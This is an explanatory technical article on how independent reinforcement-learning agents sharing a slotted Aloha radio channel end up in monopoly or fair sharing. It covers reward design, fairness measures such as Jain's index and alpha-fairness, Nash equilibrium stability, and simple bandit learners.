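# Monopoly and fair sharing among learning agents on a shared channel: how the reward decides

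## The shared channel, the learning agents and the measures of fairness

A shared channel is a communication medium, such as a radio band, on which transmissions that overlap in time destroy each other. The devices on it therefore need a way to decide who sends when. In many networks a central controller assigns the turns. In others each device decides for itself, and in a growing body of research the devices learn when to send by trial and error. These learners sometimes divide the channel evenly, but often one or a few transmit all the time while the rest stay silent. The outcome depends largely on the reward, which is the score the designer gives each learner for its actions, but also on the learning method, the learner's memory and the layout of the network.

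The simplest scheme without a controller is Aloha, which the University of Hawaii first used in a radio network in 1971. Slotted Aloha, a version with a common clock, still serves satellite links and small connected devices, and most research on learned channel access starts from it.

### The slotted channel

Time is divided into slots of equal length. In each slot, an agent, meaning a device together with its decision program, either transmits one packet or stays idle. If exactly one agent transmits, its packet arrives. If two or more transmit, their packets collide and are all lost. If none transmits, the slot is wasted. The network's throughput is the fraction of slots in which a packet arrives.

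Agents usually know very little about each other. In the model from *Fair Dynamic Spectrum Access via Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Botelho and colleagues, 2025), the receiver answers each successful packet with a short acknowledgement. An agent that transmits and hears no acknowledgement knows that it collided. An agent that idles hears nothing, so it cannot tell an empty slot from one that another agent used. Agents also don't know how many others share the channel. An idle agent misses information as well as the chance to deliver a packet, because it can find out that the channel has become free only by transmitting.

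Most of these models also assume that every agent always has a packet waiting, so any silent agent is being starved. In a real network, a silent device may just have nothing to send, so a low share is weaker evidence of unfairness.

### What it means to learn independently

In reinforcement learning a program improves its behaviour from the rewards that follow its actions. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action: "transmit with probability 0.3" is a policy, and so is "transmit after every idle slot". From past rewards the agent builds a value estimate for each action, a running forecast of what that action brings. Zhao and Dai (2025), in *Throughput-Optimal Random Access*, use one of the simplest update rules:

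new estimate = old estimate + s × (reward − old estimate)

Here s is the learning rate, a number above 0 and at most 1. In an example with s = 0.1, the estimate for transmitting starts at 0, and the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a collision. One success raises the estimate to 0.1, and a second raises it to 0.19. A collision then lowers it to 0.171.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate might never discover that another action is better. Most learners therefore explore, meaning they sometimes try an action that looks worse. One method picks an action at random in a small fraction of slots. Another, called softmax, gives every action some chance of being picked and gives actions with higher estimates a larger chance.

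Learners also differ in memory. A bandit, the most basic kind, keeps one estimate per action, regardless of what happened in the previous slot. Agents with memory base their choices on recent events. Zhang and colleagues' agents, for example, feed their own actions and results from the last fifteen slots into a neural network. Their estimates also include discounted rewards from later slots.

An independent learner updates its own policy from its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of its environment. But those agents are learning too, so the environment changes. Suppose agent B transmits in one slot out of ten. Agent A's transmissions then succeed nine times out of ten, and its estimate of the value of transmitting rises. If B later learns to transmit in nine slots out of ten, A's transmissions fail nine times out of ten, and its estimate is out of date. Szczech,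 Wojnar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bandits Learn to Share a Channel?*, describe the environment as non-stationary for this reason. Q-learning, a standard method for learning value estimates, is guaranteed under certain conditions to reach the best policy when a single agent faces a fixed environment that it can fully observe. Non-stationarity removes that guarantee, and Naparstek and Cohen (2017), in *Deep Multi-User Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Dynamic Spectrum Access*, note that no such general guarantee exists with several agents.

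Learners are independent if each one does its own updating, even if they all receive the same reward. Naparstek and Cohen's agents don't meet this definition, because a central unit trains one neural network for all of them in advance. Each agent then uses its copy of the network to make decisions from its own acknowledgements. Good sharing after joint training is therefore only indirect evidence about agents that learn separately.

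### How much traffic the channel can carry

Suppose each of n agents transmits with the same probability p in every slot, whatever happened earlier. A given agent succeeds if it transmits, which has probability p, and if the other n − 1 agents all idle, which has probability (1 − p)^(n−1). Its throughput is the product of the two, and the throughput of the network is n times as large:

T(p) = n p (1 − p)^(n−1)

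The derivative of T is n (1 − p)^(n−2) (1 − np). It is positive when p is below 1/n and negative when p is above 1/n, so throughput peaks at p = 1/n. Xie and Weber (2016) state this result as a lemma in *On the Aloha throughput-fairness tradeoff*. At p = 1/n, the agents together make one attempt per slot on average.

Putting p = 1/n into the formula gives a best throughput of (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is 0.5 for two agents, 0.41 for five and 0.39 for ten. This expression equals 1 divided by (1 + 1/(n−1))^(n−1). The denominator approaches e as n grows, so throughput falls towards 1/e, about 0.37, but always stays above it. In a large network at this optimum, roughly 37 per cent of slots carry a packet, another 37 per cent are empty and 26 per cent hold collisions.

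Agents that transmit at random with fixed probabilities can raise their total throughput by using unequal probabilities. In Xie and Weber's analysis, the efficient settings, where no agent can gain unless another loses, are those in which the transmission probabilities add up to one. For two agents with probabilities p and 1 − p, the first succeeds in a fraction p² of slots and the second in a fraction (1 − p)², so total throughput rises only as the probabilities become more unequal. The total is 0.50 when they are equal, 0.58 at 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.82 at 0.9 and 0.1, where the second agent gets 0.01. It reaches 1 when the first agent always transmits and the second never does.

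Coordination removes the conflict. If one agent transmits in odd slots and the other in even slots, every slot carries a packet and each agent gets half. Such turn-taking needs a cue, which an agent that transmits at random lacks. Zhang and colleagues supply one by giving each agent a slot counter that runs from 0 to 15 in binary. An agent can learn to transmit when the last digit is 1 and to idle when it is 0. Memory of the previous slot can also serve as the cue, since two agents that each switch action in every slot will keep alternating once they are out of step. If they start in step, they collide in every second slot and leave the others empty, so they first need some randomness to get out of step.

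Turn-taking thus has a throughput of 1, and so does a monopoly, in which one agent transmits in every slot and the others never do. A researcher who looks only at total throughput cannot tell them apart, and may even mistake a shift toward monopoly for progress. In an experiment in *KISS* (2026), a study of learned access to a slotted wireless channel, removing the penalties for delay raised total throughput to a peak of about 0.85 but destroyed fairness.

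### Measuring equality

The usual measure of equality comes from Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*. If agent i receives the amount x_i, Jain's index is

J = (x_1 + … + x_n)² / (n (x_1² + … + x_n²))

The index equals 1 when all shares are equal. If k out of n agents split everything evenly and the others get nothing, it equals k/n. Their example is a gift of 20 dollars to 100 people. Giving each person 20 cents results in an index of 1, while giving ten people 2 dollars each results in 0.10. The lowest possible value, 1/n, occurs when one agent has a monopoly.

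That floor makes the index easy to misread. A value of 0.5 among ten agents could mean that five of them share the channel equally, while among two agents it means that one has everything. The index also ignores scale. Two agents that collide almost all the time and succeed once each in 100 slots score a perfect 1. Jain's index and throughput therefore need to be read together. For example, Zhang and colleagues report a throughput of 1.00 and an index of 0.10 for a standard learner with ten agents on one band, and those two numbers are enough to identify a monopoly.

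A different approach puts efficiency and equality into one score. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, introduced a family of such scores for data networks, now known as alpha-fairness. Each agent's amount x goes through a function and the results are added up. The function is

- x^(1−α) / (1 − α) if α is not 1
- ln x if α is 1

The parameter α sets how much less an extra success counts for an agent that already has many. One more success for an agent with x successes adds about x^(−α) to the score. With α = 0, every success counts the same and the score is the total number of successes. With α = 1, called proportional fairness, one more success for an agent with 10 adds about five times as much to the score as one more for an agent with 50. With α = 2, it adds about 25 times as much. As α grows without limit, the best allocation approaches max-min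 fairness, which gives priority to the worst-off agent.

Mo and Walrand attribute the fairness to the way the function flattens as x grows. As a result, moving a unit from an agent with more to an agent with less raises the total. On a single link of fixed capacity, any steadily flattening function gives the highest total when the shares are equal, so every α above zero has the same best outcome. The value of α still affects how poorly the other outcomes score, which matters to a learner that has to move from one outcome to another.

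The table covers two agents over 100 slots. Its last column adds one to each agent's successes before taking the logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

| Successes of the two agents | Sum | Jain's index | Sum of ln(1 + successes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 4.6 |
| 99 and 1 | 100 | 0.51 | 5.3 |
| 90 and 10 | 100 | 0.61 | 6.9 |
| 50 and 50 | 100 | 1.00 | 7.9 |
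| 25 and 25 | 50 | 1.00 | 6.5 |

From the monopoly to the equal split, the sum stays the same, Jain's index doubles, and the logarithmic score rises from 4.6 to 7.9. The bottom row shows what two coin-tossing agents with p = 1/2 achieve on average. Their Jain's index equals that of turn-taking, although half the slots are wasted. Their logarithmic score is lower than that of turn-taking and even the 90–10 split, but well above that of the monopoly. The logarithmic score is steepest when an agent has almost no successes. In the second row, a single success for the starved agent adds 0.7, whereas moving one slot between agents that have about 50 each changes almost nothing.

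### Fair over what period?

All these measures are calculated over a window of time, and the choice of window can reverse the result. If one agent transmits for 50 slots and the other for the next 50, Jain's index is 1 over the full 100 slots but 0.5, the value for a monopoly, over either half. If the agents instead alternate every slot, the index is 1 over any even number of consecutive slots.

Zhao and Dai separate short-term fairness, which they compute over a stated window of slots, from long-term fairness, which concerns the averages as time goes to infinity. Identical agents that keep taking turns on the channel are fair in the long term however slowly they alternate, but a device that waits an hour for its turn may still be useless. The problem predates learning agents. In *An Analysis of Short-Term Fairness in Wireless Media Access Protocols*, Koksal, Kassab and Balakrishnan found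 that a protocol of the kind used in wireless local networks, in which devices listen before sending and back off after collisions, is unfair over short periods even with few users.

Very short windows, by contrast, make fair sharing look unfair. Twenty agents that toss ideal coins produce about 38 successes in 100 slots, fewer than two each, so luck alone will make the counts uneven. In simulations with 20 agents, Szczech and colleagues measured how long a window had to be before Jain's index reached 0.9. Their softmax learners needed about 450 slots. One version of Zhao and Dai's learner, in which an agent that succeeds tends to hold the channel for a while, needed about 2,200. Another version, tuned for high throughput, did not reach 0.9 within the range they examined.

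Averaging throughputs over repeated simulations can also mislead. If two identical agents each monopolize the channel permanently in half of the runs, their average throughputs over all runs are equal, even though every run ended in a monopoly. Researchers therefore have to compute the fairness index for each run before averaging it.

### Four kinds of reward

The designer's choice of reward decides which of these quantities a learner tries to raise. Four kinds recur in the research.

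An own-success reward depends only on what happened to the agent's own packets. Zhao and Dai give a reward of 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Szczech and colleagues also subtract 1 for a collision, and Zhang and colleagues' standard learner receives 3 for a success, −1 for a collision and 0 for idling. An agent can calculate this reward from its acknowledgements alone, which helps explain its popularity. The outcome also depends on the learning rule. With the same own-success formula, Szczech and colleagues saw agents share the channel equally under some rules, and one or a few agents control it under others.

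A fairness-index reward is also individual, but it includes a measure of equality, such as Jain's index or the distance between the agent's share and the mean share. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) describes a similar approach, in which a central planner allocates resources to maximise a weighted mix of total utility and a fairness measure. An independent learner can adjust only its own action, and its reward typically combines the fairness measure with its own throughput instead of total utility.

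Under a total-throughput reward, every agent receives 1 whenever any agent succeeds. Agents therefore need to know when the others succeed, and in Zhao and Dai's version the receiver broadcasts its acknowledgements to all of them. Maximizing total throughput is the α = 0 case of alpha-fairness.

A proportional-fairness reward is also the same for all agents, and equals or nearly equals the sum of the logarithms of their throughputs. This sum is complete only at the end of a run, which makes it hard for a learner to work out which of its many actions helped. Naparstek and Cohen therefore spread the reward over the slots, giving every agent 1/m when any agent achieves its m-th success. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m grows almost exactly like ln m, apart from a constant of about 0.58, so these rewards add up to nearly the right total. Every agent receives 1 when a silent agent first succeeds,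 but only 0.01 when a monopolist succeeds for the hundredth time.

The 100-slot example shows how the four differ. In the table, the fairness-index reward is half the agent's own throughput plus half of Jain's index.

| Reward | What the two agents receive at 100 and 0 | What they receive at 50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Own-success (1 per success) | 100 and 0 | 50 and 50 |
| Fairness-index (half and half) | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
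| Total-throughput | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 |
| Proportional-fairness, as the sum of ln(1 + successes) | 4.6 and 4.6 | 7.9 and 7.9 |

A monopolist with the own-success reward loses half its reward by sharing the channel equally. With the total-throughput reward, sharing changes neither agent's reward. The half-and-half mix gives the monopolist the same reward either way, and with any smaller weight on Jain's index it would get more from monopoly. The proportional-fairness reward is the only one that gives both agents more under an equal split.

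## What game theory predicts for each reward

Agents that change their behaviour one at a time may be unable to reach an outcome even if it would give every agent more reward. Game theory's central concept for studying this is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own policy. Independent learners each change only their own policy, so they tend to leave any outcome that isn't an equilibrium. They also leave some equilibria, which on a shared channel are often the fair ones.

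### Two agents with an own-success reward

Suppose agents A and B each receive 1 for a success, −c for a collision and 0 for idling, where c is the collision penalty. Each cell below lists A's reward and then B's.

| | B transmits | B idles |
|---|---|---|
| A transmits | −c, −c | 1, 0 |
| A idles | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

When rewards are scaled so that a success is worth 1, c is 1 for Szczech and colleagues, 1/3 for Zhang and colleagues' standard learner, and 0 for Zhao and Dai's reward.

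If B transmits with probability q, A's transmission succeeds with probability 1 − q and collides with probability q. On average it pays

(1 − q) − cq = 1 − (1 + c)q

Idling always gives a reward of 0, so A does better by transmitting when q is below 1/(1 + c) and by idling when q is above it. When q equals 1/(1 + c), the two actions give the same expected reward.

When c is positive, this game has three equilibria. In the first, A always transmits and B stays silent. A would lose its reward of 1 by idling, and B would get −c by transmitting. The second is the same with the roles reversed. In the third, both agents transmit with probability 1/(1 + c), and neither can gain by changing because every choice has an expected reward of 0. *CSMA Local Area Networking under Dynamic Altruism* (2012) compares the two-player Aloha game to chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each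 wants the other to swerve.

The symmetric equilibrium is fair, but the agents earn nothing from it. With c = 1, each agent transmits half the time, succeeds in a quarter of the slots and collides in another quarter, so its average reward is 0. In a monopoly, the monopolist gets 1 and the silent agent gets 0. Moving from the symmetric equilibrium to a monopoly therefore raises one agent's reward without lowering the other's. Each agent would earn 0.125 per slot if both transmitted a quarter of the time, but then either could earn more by transmitting more often.

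### Larger networks

Inaltekin, Chiang and colleagues (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Selfish Transmitters Sharing a Common Channel*, describe the equilibria for n agents. Any one agent can be the monopolist, which makes n equilibria. In addition, any group of k agents, with k at least 2, can share the channel at random while everyone else stays silent. If all agents have the same penalty, each member of the group transmits with probability

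p = 1 − (c/(1 + c))^(1/(k−1))

For k = 2 this is 1/(1 + c), as before. The formula follows from the same indifference condition. A member's average reward from transmitting is 0 only if the probability that the other k − 1 members all idle is c/(1 + c). An agent outside the group faces one more rival than a member does, so its average reward from transmitting would be less than 0.

Ten agents thus have 1,023 equilibria, one for every possible group of transmitting agents. All ten transmit in only one of them. The equilibrium condition therefore rules out little, and the count doesn't predict how often each equilibrium will occur, because learners may reach some far more often than others.

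Some early work made assumptions that rule out a lasting monopoly. In *Stability of Multipacket Slotted Aloha with Selfish Users and Perfect Information*, MacKenzie and Wicker penalize every transmission and require all users to follow the same strategy, on the grounds that Aloha users are indistinguishable. Their users also leave the game after delivering one packet. A lasting monopoly needs at least two different strategies and an agent that keeps sending. Learning agents may start out identical, but chance soon gives them different histories, after which their policies can differ.

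### Why a small lead grows

Let x and y be the transmission probabilities of A and B. Suppose each agent raises or lowers its probability at a rate equal to the advantage of transmitting over idling:

dx/dt = 1 − (1 + c)y

dy/dt = 1 − (1 + c)x

Now write u and v for the distances of x and y from the equilibrium value 1/(1 + c). The equations become du/dt = −(1 + c)v and dv/dt = −(1 + c)u. Adding and subtracting them separates two kinds of disturbance:

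d(u + v)/dt = −(1 + c)(u + v)

d(u − v)/dt = (1 + c)(u − v)

The first equation describes agents that both transmit too often or both too rarely. They correct this together until the disturbance dies out. The second describes one agent's lead over the other, which grows exponentially. The equilibrium is therefore a saddle point. Only agents with exactly equal transmission probabilities would reach it, and random successes soon make those probabilities unequal.

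For example, suppose c = 1, A starts out transmitting with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.49, and each update changes both probabilities by 0.05 times the advantage. A's slightly higher rate makes B's packets collide more often, so B transmits less. A's packets then succeed more often, so A transmits more. Each step multiplies the gap between them by 1.1, and after 42 steps A always transmits and B never does.

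The same thing happens to agents that jump straight to their best reply. In *Selfish Random Access*, Inaltekin, Chiang and Poor (2012) studied two users whose collision penalties vary at random, with each user knowing only its own. A user transmits when its current penalty is below a threshold. In their example, the penalties average 1 and noise destroys a quarter of the packets that don't collide. At the fair equilibrium, both thresholds are 0.65 and each user transmits about 48 per cent of the time. But when the users started from equal thresholds and took turns updating them, the thresholds ended at 2.1 and 0.1, so one user transmitted about 88 per cent of the time and the other about 10 per cent. When the average penalty was 2, the only equilibrium was fair and stable. Instability therefore depends on the parameter values as well as on the form of the reward.

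### Which equilibria can learners reach?

General theorems support the two-agent calculation for a large family of learning rules called "follow the regularised leader". An agent using such a rule adds up the estimated past reward of each action and favours the action with the highest total, while a penalty term keeps it from committing too early. The theorems use the concept of a strict equilibrium, in which any agent would get less reward if it were the only one to change its policy.

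Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, proved that only strict equilibria can be stable and attracting under these rules when agents learn continuously and without noise. For equilibria in which every agent randomizes over all its actions, the proof follows a set of starting points in the space of accumulated rewards. The learning rule moves and stretches this set but never changes its volume. An attracting equilibrium would have to shrink the set, so none of these equilibria can be attracting.

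*Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) extended the result to agents that learn in steps from noisy rewards, including agents that see only the reward of the action they took. It also proved the converse, so an equilibrium holds and attracts nearby learners with high probability if and only if it is strict. Near a strict equilibrium, the equilibrium action earns clearly more than any other, so the average update points towards the equilibrium. The learning rate shrinks over time, which keeps the accumulated noise small. Near a random equilibrium, the reward signals for two actions keep differing noticeably from slot to slot, which pushes the agent away.

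On a shared channel with c above 0, the n monopolies are strict equilibria, but the equilibria in which several agents share at random are not strict, because each of those agents is indifferent between its two actions. Under these rules, the monopolies are therefore the only equilibria that attract learners in this sense.

A weaker requirement than attraction is that learners starting near a fair equilibrium stay near it. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, studied a requirement of this kind, which they call uniform stability. They proved that a random equilibrium in a region of uniform stability must be efficient, in the sense that no small joint change can raise every agent's reward once the part that agent cannot influence is excluded.

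The symmetric equilibrium fails this test. In the notation above, −(1 + c)uv remains for both agents. If one agent transmits a little more and the other a little less, uv is negative and both amounts rise. More elaborate learning rules may not help much either. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) proves that agents can learn some random equilibria only with rules that have unstable internal components.

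EXP3, one of the rules that Szczech and colleagues tested, appears to be a counterexample. It belongs to this family, yet their EXP3 agents ended with nearly equal transmission probabilities. The agents may have learned too slowly for any of them to gain a large lead. At the fair equilibrium with c = 1, each of ten agents transmits with probability 0.074. Linearising the standard form of EXP3 around that point, with their exploration setting of 0.001, suggests that a lead would only about triple over the 30,000 slots of a run. The theorems describe the eventual outcome of learning, which a real device may not run long enough to reach.

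### Randomised choice can keep the agents equal

Softmax learners never settle completely on one action, and with enough randomness the symmetric point becomes stable. With two actions, the softmax rule, also known as logit choice, makes an agent transmit with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × advantage))

where the advantage is the estimated value of transmitting minus that of idling. The number β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and as β grows it becomes more certain to take the better action.

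For c = 1, the symmetric point is at probability 1/2 for every β. Suppose B's probability q rises above 1/2 by a small amount d. A's advantage from transmitting, 1 − 2q, then falls by 2d. The softmax curve has a slope of β/4 at its midpoint, so A's probability falls by βd/2. If β is below 2, each response is smaller than the change that caused it, and the disturbance dies out. If β is above 2, each response is larger than the last, and the agents' probabilities move apart.

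*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) derives the general stability condition for softmax learners that keep a value estimate for each action. For this game, a symmetric point at probability x is stable when β(1 + c)x(1 − x) is less than 1. The paper also shows that two such learners always come to rest instead of cycling. Solving its equations for c = 1 gives the following resting points.

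| Inverse temperature β | Transmission probabilities | Fraction of slots in which each succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 2.2 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.56 and 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.93 and 0.07 | 0.86 and 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.96 and less than 0.001 |

A modest change in β thus separates equal sharing from near-monopoly. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so doubling the rewards can shift softmax learners from sharing to monopoly even though it leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged.

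When the agents share equally in this way, half the slots still carry nothing. Kianercy and Galstyan use the average reward of each action, which leaves out the lucky and unlucky streaks of a learner that updates after every slot.

### The two effects of the collision penalty

Without a penalty, transmitting earns an expected reward of 1 − q, where q is the probability that the other agent transmits. This is never worse than idling, and better whenever the other agent sometimes idles. Both agents therefore keep raising their transmission probabilities, the symmetric equilibrium moves to q = 1, and throughput falls to zero. *CSMA Local Area Networking under Dynamic Altruism* likewise lists a stable deadlock, in which everyone always transmits, in an earlier Aloha game with costs based on throughput.

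Monopoly is still an equilibrium when c = 0, but a fragile one. The silent agent loses nothing by transmitting, and it gains if the monopolist sometimes idles to explore. No equilibrium of this game is strict, so the theorem of Giannou and colleagues identifies no outcome at which the learners would stay. *Agentic Markets* (2025), a study of learning agents in markets, gives examples in which learners fail to settle even though an equilibrium without randomisation exists, because that equilibrium is not strict.

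A positive penalty prevents the collapse because constant collisions now earn less than silence. But it also makes silence strictly the best reply to a monopolist. If the monopolist idles in a fraction e of slots, a rival that transmits at random moments earns e − c(1 − e) per attempt, which is negative when e is below c/(1 + c). A larger penalty raises this threshold, so the monopolist can idle more often before a rival gains by transmitting. The threshold is about 5 per cent of slots with c = 0.05, a quarter with c = 1/3, and half with c = 1.

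A small penalty would make monopolies easier to challenge, but it also leads to more collisions when agents share at random. Inaltekin and colleagues found that, in a large network at the equilibrium where everyone transmits, the number of attempts per slot approaches ln((1 + c)/c), where c is the penalty. Throughput approaches (c/(1 + c)) ln((1 + c)/c), which is 0.22 for c = 0.1, 0.37 for c = 0.58 (matching the 1/e limit for equal random access) and 0.18 for c = 4.

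In *Selfish Random Access*, Inaltekin and colleagues plotted the same rise and fall for five users. They concluded that selfishness need not reduce throughput if a designer can steer the users to the best point. They suggested, for example, that a central controller announce more noise than there is, which lowers the users' transmission rates. These calculations assume that all users stay at the same transmission probability. A well-chosen penalty improves this symmetric equilibrium but does not remove the saddle.

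The penalty also makes turn-taking stable. If A has the odd slots and B the even ones, and both follow a clock, B would lose c by transmitting in one of A's slots and 1 by idling in one of its own. So under the own-success reward, neither agent gains by changing its behavior alone, whether they take turns or one has a monopoly. The theorems about agents that choose a single transmission probability can't be used to predict whether agents with a clock or a memory will reach turn-taking or monopoly.

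### Naparstek and Cohen's theorems

Naparstek and Cohen analysed three of the four kinds of reward for N users and K separate channels, where each user picks at most one channel per slot. They looked for subgame perfect equilibria, meaning policies that remain in equilibrium after any history of play.

Their first theorem concerns the own-success reward without a penalty. If there are at least as many channels as users, each user can have its own channel, and nobody can improve on that. If users outnumber channels, there are very inefficient equilibria in which every channel is occupied and every user stays on one channel and transmits in every slot. A user alone on its channel already gets the maximum reward. A user that shares a channel gets nothing, but it would also get nothing by idling or switching channels, because every other channel is occupied. With three users and two channels,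 one user can hold a channel permanently while the other two collide forever on the second. With a single channel, nobody ever succeeds. Naparstek and Cohen say they use joint training to avoid these equilibria.

The second theorem applies when users outnumber channels. Any schedule in which exactly one user transmits on each channel in each slot is Pareto optimal. Under such a schedule, whether it is a monopoly or turn-taking, total reward is already at its maximum, so no user can get more unless another gets less.

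The third theorem covers rewards shared by all users. At the end of T slots, every user receives the alpha-fair score of the users' success counts, x_1 to x_N. The best outcome maximises this score, given that the counts add up to at most KT. At that maximum, one more success must add the same amount to the score whichever user gets it. If α is above 0, this requires equal counts, so each user gets KT/N successes. If α is 0, every success adds 1, so any division without collisions or empty slots is optimal.

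These optimal schedules are also equilibria, because a user that transmits out of turn causes a collision and a user that skips its turn leaves a slot empty. But the theorem does not rule out other equilibria, so although equal sharing is the best outcome for α above 0, learners may get stuck in another equilibrium.

### Shared rewards for agents that cannot take turns

Monopoly and sharing tie under the total-throughput reward only if agents can coordinate their turns. If each agent has a fixed transmission probability, monopoly is strictly better. In Xie and Weber's analysis, total throughput rises as two agents' probabilities become more unequal, so when one agent gets ahead of the other, both receive a higher reward. With n agents, total throughput is a linear function of each agent's probability when the others stay fixed, so moving an agent's probability to the better of 0 and 1 never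 lowers the total. Repeating this for each agent leads to a schedule where one agent always transmits and the rest never do. That monopoly has a throughput of 1, against about 0.37 for equal random access in a large network, so learners that monopolise the channel are maximising the reward they were given.

The logarithmic reward has the opposite effect on such agents. The throughputs of two agents are x(1 − y) and y(1 − x), and the sum of their logarithms rearranges to

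ln(x(1 − x)) + ln(y(1 − y))

The first term depends only on A and the second only on B, so each agent's best probability is 1/2 whatever the other does. Agents that followed this score in small steps would therefore both reach 1/2 from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1, without meeting a saddle point. For n agents, the same rearrangement gives a best probability of 1/n, which Naparstek and Cohen also cite as the proportionally fair setting. However, the score uses long-run throughputs, and an agent that learns from single slots has to discover the benefit of sharing from individual successes and failures.

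### Moving one slot away from a monopolist

Suppose agent A has M successes in a run and agent B has m, where M is larger than m + 1. Now give one of A's slots to B. The total number of successes does not change, so the total-throughput reward is indifferent to the move. In the logarithmic reward, using the version in which an agent's m-th success is worth 1/m, the change is

1/(m + 1) − 1/M

This is 0.99 at 100 and 0, about 0.008 at 60 and 40, and only 0.0004 at 51 and 49.

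However, the move requires A to idle and B to transmit in the same slot. If only one of them changes its action, the agents lose a success. The table shows this for a starting point of 100 and 0.

| Change in one slot | Total-throughput reward | Logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|
| A idles, B stays silent | −1 | −0.01 |
| A transmits, B transmits too | −1 | −0.01 |
| A idles, B transmits | 0 | +0.99 |

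A monopoly can therefore be an equilibrium even under a reward that makes it nearly the worst way to fill the channel. Neither agent can improve the outcome by changing its strategy alone, and independent learners cannot coordinate a change.

Exploration offers a way out, because B will sometimes happen to transmit just when A idles. Let B transmit in a fraction e of slots. If A idles in a given slot, the expected gain from B's success is e/(m + 1). If A transmits, the expected gain from its own success is (1 − e)/M. Idling is the better choice when

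e > (m + 1)/(M + m + 1)

At 100 and 0 under the logarithmic reward, A gains by giving way once B transmits in only about 1 per cent of slots. Under the total-throughput reward, B must transmit in 50 per cent. The logarithmic reward therefore makes escape from monopoly much easier, but not certain, since a learner whose exploration has fallen below 1 per cent would stay where it is.

The required fraction rises as B catches up, and is already 41 per cent at 60 and 40. Random attempts can start the move away from monopoly but cannot produce orderly turn-taking by themselves.

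### What equilibrium analysis cannot show about deep learners

Most of these results do not cover deep learners, which use neural networks to choose their actions. Naparstek and Cohen acknowledge that convergence to the best policy is an open question for deep reinforcement learning, even with a single agent. To explain why users often find good schedules, they offer an intuition about what the network can infer from its history, but no proof.

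The theorems on strict equilibria apply to agents that repeatedly choose from the same small set of actions and keep a running score for each. A deep learner with memory can respond to whole sequences of events, so its possible policies include monopoly, strict alternation, long turns and many unequal schedules. Many of these can be equilibria under the same reward, so listing the equilibria is not enough to predict which ones a network will find.

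The equilibrium test checks whether an agent could gain by changing its behaviour in one situation while leaving the rest of its policy alone. But a neural network uses the same parameters for many situations, so an update after a collision may also change what the agent does after a success. The agent may therefore be unable to make a change that would increase its reward, or may make one that doesn't.

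The stability results are also local. They show that a strict equilibrium attracts learners already close to it, which is weak evidence about a network that starts with random parameters. According to *Agentic Markets*, gradient-based learners can fail to reach a strict equilibrium from some starting points even when the game has only one. More broadly, a 2003 theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell, which So and Ma discuss, shows that no stable learning process in which agents ignore one another's rewards can converge to every Nash equilibrium.

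If two identical deep learners start with random parameters and c = 1, symmetry makes a monopoly by A exactly as likely as a monopoly by B. But the reward alone does not determine how often the two end in a monopoly, which also depends on the learning rule, the exploration schedule, the memory and the length of training.

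## How simple learners turn one success into permanent control

Bandits are simple enough to analyse slot by slot. Zhao and Dai designed two for a shared channel: MTOA-L (local) uses the own-success reward, and MTOA-G (global) uses the total-throughput reward. In their basic form, both give the channel permanently to whichever agent succeeds first. Szczech and colleagues later kept a single reward and changed the learning rule instead.

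### One way to transmit and many ways to idle

Each of Zhao and Dai's agents has L + 1 actions. One is to transmit, and the other L all mean staying idle, but the agent keeps a separate estimate for each action. All estimates start at 0. In every slot the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random, and then updates that action's estimate with learning rate s.

The agents don't explore in any other way. At the start all L + 1 actions are tied, so each agent transmits with probability 1/(L + 1). The number of duplicate idle actions, L, sets how often an undecided agent transmits. With L = 1 it transmits in half of all slots, and 100 such agents would practically never get a packet through. With L = 99 each transmits in one slot out of 100, which is the best rate for 100 agents that all transmit at random with the same probability.

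### The first success decides

Under the own-success reward, an agent receives 1 for a success and 0 for a collision or an idle slot. In this example, s = 0.5 and all agents except A and B happen to stay idle.

| Slot | Event | A's estimate for transmitting | B's estimate for transmitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both idle | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A and B collide | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A transmits alone | 0.5 | 0 |
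| 4 | A transmits alone | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | A and B collide | 0.375 | 0 |
| 6 | A transmits alone | 0.6875 | 0 |

The collision in slot 2 doesn't change the agents' estimates, because a reward of 0 leaves an estimate of 0 unchanged. After slot 3, A's estimate for transmitting is above 0, while its estimates for idling stay at exactly 0 because idling never brings a reward. A therefore transmits in every slot from then on. A collision halves A's estimate for transmitting but can't bring it to 0. After twenty collisions in a row, an estimate that started near 1 would be about one millionth, and A would still transmit.

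B can no longer succeed, because A is always on the channel. B's estimates all remain at 0, so it keeps choosing at random among L + 1 tied actions. It is mostly silent only because most of these actions are idle ones, and it still transmits now and then. B never learns that transmitting is useless or that idling is better.

In the game-theoretic account of monopoly, a collision penalty keeps the other agents silent. Zhao and Dai's reward has no such penalty, and the other agents stay mostly silent because they have many idle actions to choose from. The number of idle actions, L, also determines the network's throughput under a monopoly. With 100 agents and L = 99, the other 99 agents all stay idle in only 37 per cent of slots, so throughput is 0.37 even though one agent gets every success. With L = 9,999, they all stay idle in 99 per cent of slots, but the first success takes about 100 slots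 on average instead of about three.

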